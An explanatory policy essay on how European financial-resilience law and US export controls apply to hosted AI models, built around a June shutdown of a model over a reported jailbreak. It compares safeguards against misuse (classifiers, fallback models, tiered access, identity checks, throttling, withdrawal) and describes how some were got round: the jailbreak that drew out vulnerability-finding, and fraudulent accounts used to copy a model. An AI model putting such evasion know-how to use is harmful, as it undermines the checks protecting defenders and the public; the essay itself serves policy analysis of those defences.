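The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers "ICT services", a term broad enough to include a hosted AI model. A bank must keep a register of its suppliers and consider how easily it could replace each one. For a service that supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs a tested plan for leaving the supplier and a contract that requires the supplier to keep providing the service for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere. This is the nearest European equivalent of the American rule that a telephone company needs permission to withdraw a service, but it rests on a contract and protects only financial firms.

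DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a supplier as critical. They consider how badly its failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and whether they could switch to another supplier. The supplier has six weeks to object. Supervisors can inspect a designated supplier, make recommendations, and fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses to provide information or allow an inspection. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using a critical supplier that leaves serious risks unaddressed.

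The first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. When a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, regulators therefore directly supervise the cloud provider but not Anthropic, which makes the model.

In Britain, the Treasury can designate a company as a *critical third party* under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. The Treasury must consult the financial regulators and let the company respond. A designated company has to map the resources behind its important services, test how it would cope with severe disruption, report incidents, and plan for an orderly end to a service. These rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the Treasury had designated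 no companies, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the AI and cloud providers that matter most to finance.

AI developers could qualify under either regime if enough banks relied on them for important work. Supplying a chatbot that helps staff write emails would not meet the test, but supplying a model that screens payments for fraud at most large banks might.

### Why can't these rules stop a foreign cutoff?

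The resilience rules bind banks and their suppliers, but not the US government. Suppose a German bank's contract promised a six-month transition and the US Commerce Department ordered the provider to stop at once. The provider would have to either break the contract or commit a crime in the United States. It would almost certainly break the contract, and damages would not restore the bank's access to the model.

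A local subsidiary doesn't solve this. Under DORA, banks may keep using a critical non-EU supplier only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months. But the June letter restricted transfers to any organisation incorporated abroad, which would include an American developer's own subsidiary in Dublin.

The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with listed American laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran. In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the Court of Justice held that the statute could invalidate Telekom's decision to end an Iranian bank's telephone contracts, unless keeping them would cause Telekom disproportionate losses. The Commission could add US export control law to the list, but a US AI developer's Dublin subsidiary that never held a model's weights could not keep the model running, even if European law required it to. Telekom,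 by contrast, ran its own network in Germany.

European rules can make a cutoff less damaging. A bank with a tested exit plan can move to another provider, or to an open-weight model on its own servers that no foreign government can switch off. If every bank's backup is another hosted American model, a broader order could disable both the main model and the backup.

### How did Britain and the EU respond?

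Britain's documented response to the June shutdown was an unsuccessful request for an exemption. Before the order, the EU had been trying to get access to Anthropic's most capable models. On 11 May, the Commission welcomed OpenAI's plan to let it examine GPT-5.5 and said it would like the same for Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said access would help the Commission address "certain security concerns". Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. While the June order was in force, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to give the agency Mythos 5.

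In July, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* warned that such models can create exploits in minutes or hours, for a fraction of what human experts cost. Virkkunen also said the Commission had been working with AI providers and international partners.

Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model rather than only request it, but a demand could conflict with US law. The Commission's rules allow it to ask for a model's weights, which are the part that US export controls cover most clearly. If the US Commerce Department forbade the transfer, the provider would risk a European fine for refusing the Commission and US criminal penalties for complying.

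## When can a capability be restricted while the service keeps running?

Whether a shutdown is lawful often depends on whether a milder measure would have worked. This matters under the EU's proportionality principle and under strict scrutiny in American law. Even under intermediate scrutiny, officials may not burden far more speech than necessary. An effective partial restriction also weakens the case for acting before a hearing.

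Judges therefore need to know what was technically possible at the time, which depends largely on what the provider had built before the emergency. The 2023 paper *Deployment Corrections* urged developers to prepare ways of restricting a model for some users or functions, so that they would not have to choose between doing nothing and switching it off.

### Private notice

The mildest measure is to tell the developer about a flaw privately and allow time to fix it. The developer needs a monitored reporting channel and staff who can reproduce the problem. Private notice can be given the same day and takes nothing away from users, but the danger continues until the fix is ready. This measure fails if the developer ignores the report or if attackers already know how to exploit the flaw.

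The administration says that giving the company notice failed in June. A senior official cited in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's handling of the reported flaw. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the order arrived. That is very short, even though a hosted model should need far less time to repair than the 90 days the software industry often allows.

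Setting a deadline requires some agreement on how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale that runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand. It takes account of four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

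If Anthropic's tests are right, the June jailbreak would score low on the first of these. But a low score would not have settled the dispute, because officials were worried about the filter itself. Developers also have an interest in low scores. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the government to collect jailbreak reports centrally, assess their severity itself and base its response on that assessment.

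### A stronger safeguard on one kind of request

To block one kind of request, a developer needs examples of it, a classifier trained on them, and tests of how often the classifier errs. SC Media reports that Fable 5's cyber safeguards first screen the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and a classifier then makes the final decision on anything flagged.

A developer can deploy a crude filter much sooner than a precise one. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Until then, people with ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results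 got weaker answers.

The June filter took at most eighteen days, including the negotiations. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless coding requests it flags. A cruder filter might have been ready within a day or two, but it would have blocked a lot of ordinary debugging, which looks much like the work involved in the jailbreak and is one of the main things people use the model for.

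Anthropic has since loosened the cyber safeguards. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, programmers using Anthropic's coding tool with Fable 5.1, the next version of the model, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. This is partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though requests to write exploits still go to a weaker model. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June.

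A filter can fail against the next technique even if it stops the last one, so the 99% figure says little about other jailbreaks.

### Fallback to a weaker model

A provider can pass a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. This requires a second model with spare capacity, and Anthropic advises companies that use its API to configure the fallback themselves. Once configured, the fallback takes effect within a single conversation.

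The user gets an answer, but usually a worse one. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the older Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to it. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap only roughly measures how much diversion lowers performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A drop that large suggests the test counted blocked questions as wrong.

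Falling back to a weaker model does not restrict a dangerous capability if the weaker model also has it. CyberScoop notes that Opus 4.8 has impressive hacking abilities, though they are not unique and are well below those of Mythos Preview.

Users can also lose trust if the provider hides a restriction. Fable 5 shows users a notice when it diverts a question about hacking or biology, but at launch it had another restriction that deliberately weakened some answers without notice. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that people should know when a tool's answers are being weakened. A hidden restriction is also hard to challenge because the people it affects don't know about it.

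### Tiered access

Under tiered access, vetted users get abilities that the provider withholds from the public. The provider needs at least two configurations of the model and a way to decide who qualifies. It can switch quickly if both exist, as they did in June. Even so, Commerce took two weeks to approve a list of roughly 100 US institutions that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", in Anthropic's words, quoted by Mayer Brown.

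Maldonado calls this arrangement proof that narrower options existed all along. The arrangement is good evidence that Commerce did not need to cut off American power companies and banks on 12 June, but weaker evidence that Commerce could have trusted Anthropic's existing list, because officials suspected that one partner had ties to China.

The burden falls on everyone outside the list, particularly small security firms and foreign organisations. Vetting can also admit the wrong people, and officials can misuse their power to choose who gets access. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman supported safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

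Some newer arrangements restrict what users receive as well as who can have access. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code for flaws. They get a list of findings and suggested patches but cannot give the model instructions, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. This lets many more people benefit without close vetting, although a list of flaws could still help an attacker who scans another company's code.

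Tiered access has since become Anthropic's normal practice. The company keeps the split between Fable and Mythos in its 5.2 models, and lets organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for access to Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Identity and nationality checks

Checking who users are requires documents or other proof for every account. The check also has to cover people who reach the model through another company's app and may have no account with the provider. Building this system takes much longer than the few hours Anthropic had on 12 June. Every user gives up some privacy, and anyone who doesn't qualify loses the whole service.

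A determined organisation can get round these checks. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through nearly 29 million exchanges. Companies can also get access through subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI and Google reportedly supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and export law did not forbid this. Spyware makers have long moved between countries to escape export controls in a similar way.

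Identity checks still help against less organised attackers, and they make it harder for someone to return after a ban. Screening for known bad actors would do this better than checking nationality alone.

### Throttling

Throttling limits how many requests a user can make in a given time. Providers already count requests to bill for them, so they can tighten a limit almost immediately. Heavy users, such as companies that run AI agents all day, suffer most.

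*Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical developer that discovers people are using its model for large-scale spying. The developer limits the number of prompts per hour for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits. Limiting prompts suits this case because large-scale spying requires many of them. It is a poor defence against people seeking exploit code, since a single answer may be enough.

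An attacker can also spread the work over many accounts. The exchanges in Anthropic's complaint about Alibaba average about 1,160 per account, so a per-account limit would have had to be quite low to stop them.

### Full withdrawal

A provider needs little new technology to take a hosted model offline within hours. But *Deployment Corrections* warns that a shutdown can break products that other companies have built on the model, and could cause deaths in some industries.

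Withdrawing a model also takes it away from defenders. Four days after the June order, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity industry. Attackers who move to another service may also become harder to monitor. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from its most capable models to detect attacks spread over many requests, but it cannot see traffic on other companies' services.

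### The terms of the June settlement

Apart from the new filter, the settlement was mostly promises to cooperate. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for current and future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

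Anthropic published a more detailed version. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and provide staff to help test them. It will report significant jailbreaks and share the fixes so officials can check them. It also promised computing power for government research, a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, and a programme for outside researchers to submit them.

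Only the filter changed what Fable 5 would do for a user. Commerce let the model return worldwide with that filter in place, which makes it hard to argue that a permanent ban was necessary. The department has a better argument for the eighteen days before the model returned, since the filter did not exist on 12 June. A judge assessing that argument would need to know how dangerous the jailbreak was and whether a temporary, broader filter would have contained it. The government published neither its evidence nor the standard that Anthropic eventually met.

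### A filter and a shutdown compared

Suppose a hosted model receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others.

| | Dangerous requests answered per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | 0 |
| Filter | 5 | About 5,000 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 999,900 |

The filter blocks about 53 harmless requests for each dangerous one it stops. Replacing it with a shutdown would stop five more dangerous requests and block about 995,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 199,000 for each additional dangerous request stopped. That could be worthwhile if the answer to each of those five requests might help someone disable a hospital's network, but it would make no sense if the answers revealed minor bugs that were already public.

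Over eighteen days, the filter would let 90 dangerous requests through and block about 90,000 harmless ones. The shutdown would block about 18 million harmless requests.

These numbers may overstate the filter's protection, because attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts. Suspending accounts after three blocked requests would reduce the chance to about 14% per account. The attacker could then open another account, so a filter works better alongside identity checks. The requests that get through may also come from the most skilled attackers, who can do the most damage.

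The numbers also overstate the benefit of a shutdown, because they do not account for attackers switching to another model. They overstate the harm to legitimate users too, because those users could also switch and a fallback model may still answer a blocked request.

Anthropic's published figures cannot replace the invented ones, because the 99% figure covers only one jailbreak and the figure Anthropic gave at launch, under 5% of sessions, includes both correct and mistaken interventions.

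### Where milder measures reach their limits

The same cyber skills serve attack and defence. Someone who finds a software flaw can repair it or exploit it, and may send the model the same request in either case. A filter that relies only on the request therefore has to block some defenders or let some attackers through. Biology has a similar problem. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, so a filter that blocked all work on toxins would also block work on useful medicines. Tiered access helps because it uses information about the person that the request does not contain.

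No safeguard is certain to hold, so a legal rule that required a perfect filter would amount to a ban on the model. Anthropic aims instead to make jailbreaks take so much time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

Almost none of these measures work on an open-weight model after release, because the developer no longer controls the copies. Private notice and early release to defenders still work before publication. Maldonado therefore wants any required evaluation of open-weight models to happen before developers publish the weights.

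### What if other models can do the same thing?

A restriction protects people only to the extent that attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere. In the illustrative example, if four of the five remaining attackers can switch to an equally capable model, a shutdown prevents one dangerous answer a day. If Anthropic was right in June that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, the government gained very little by restricting Fable 5 alone.

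The argument has weaknesses, however. A weaker model may find the same flaw but need an expert to guide it, and the effort of switching will discourage some casual attackers. And if officials could never restrict a model whose rival was just as dangerous, every developer could point to a rival's model and none would have to act. The availability of substitutes is therefore a good reason to apply the same rule to all comparable models, and a strong objection to a burdensome order against only one of them.

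### Can a delay be worth the cost?

A delay can protect people permanently, even if other models will soon have the same ability. Once a company repairs a flaw and its customers install the update, attackers cannot use a later model to exploit that flaw against them. Anthropic gives this reason for its restricted release in April, which gave defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities before similar models became widely available or reached malicious actors.

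A delay is useful only if defenders can work during it. Project Glasswing gave defenders the model and withheld it from the public, but the June order took it away from both for the first two weeks. The delay was also likely to be short. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable 5 by July, so the two weeks defenders lost were a large part of any lead they had. The case for delay therefore supports tiered access much better than full withdrawal, unless officials have good reason to think an attacker is already among the vetted users.
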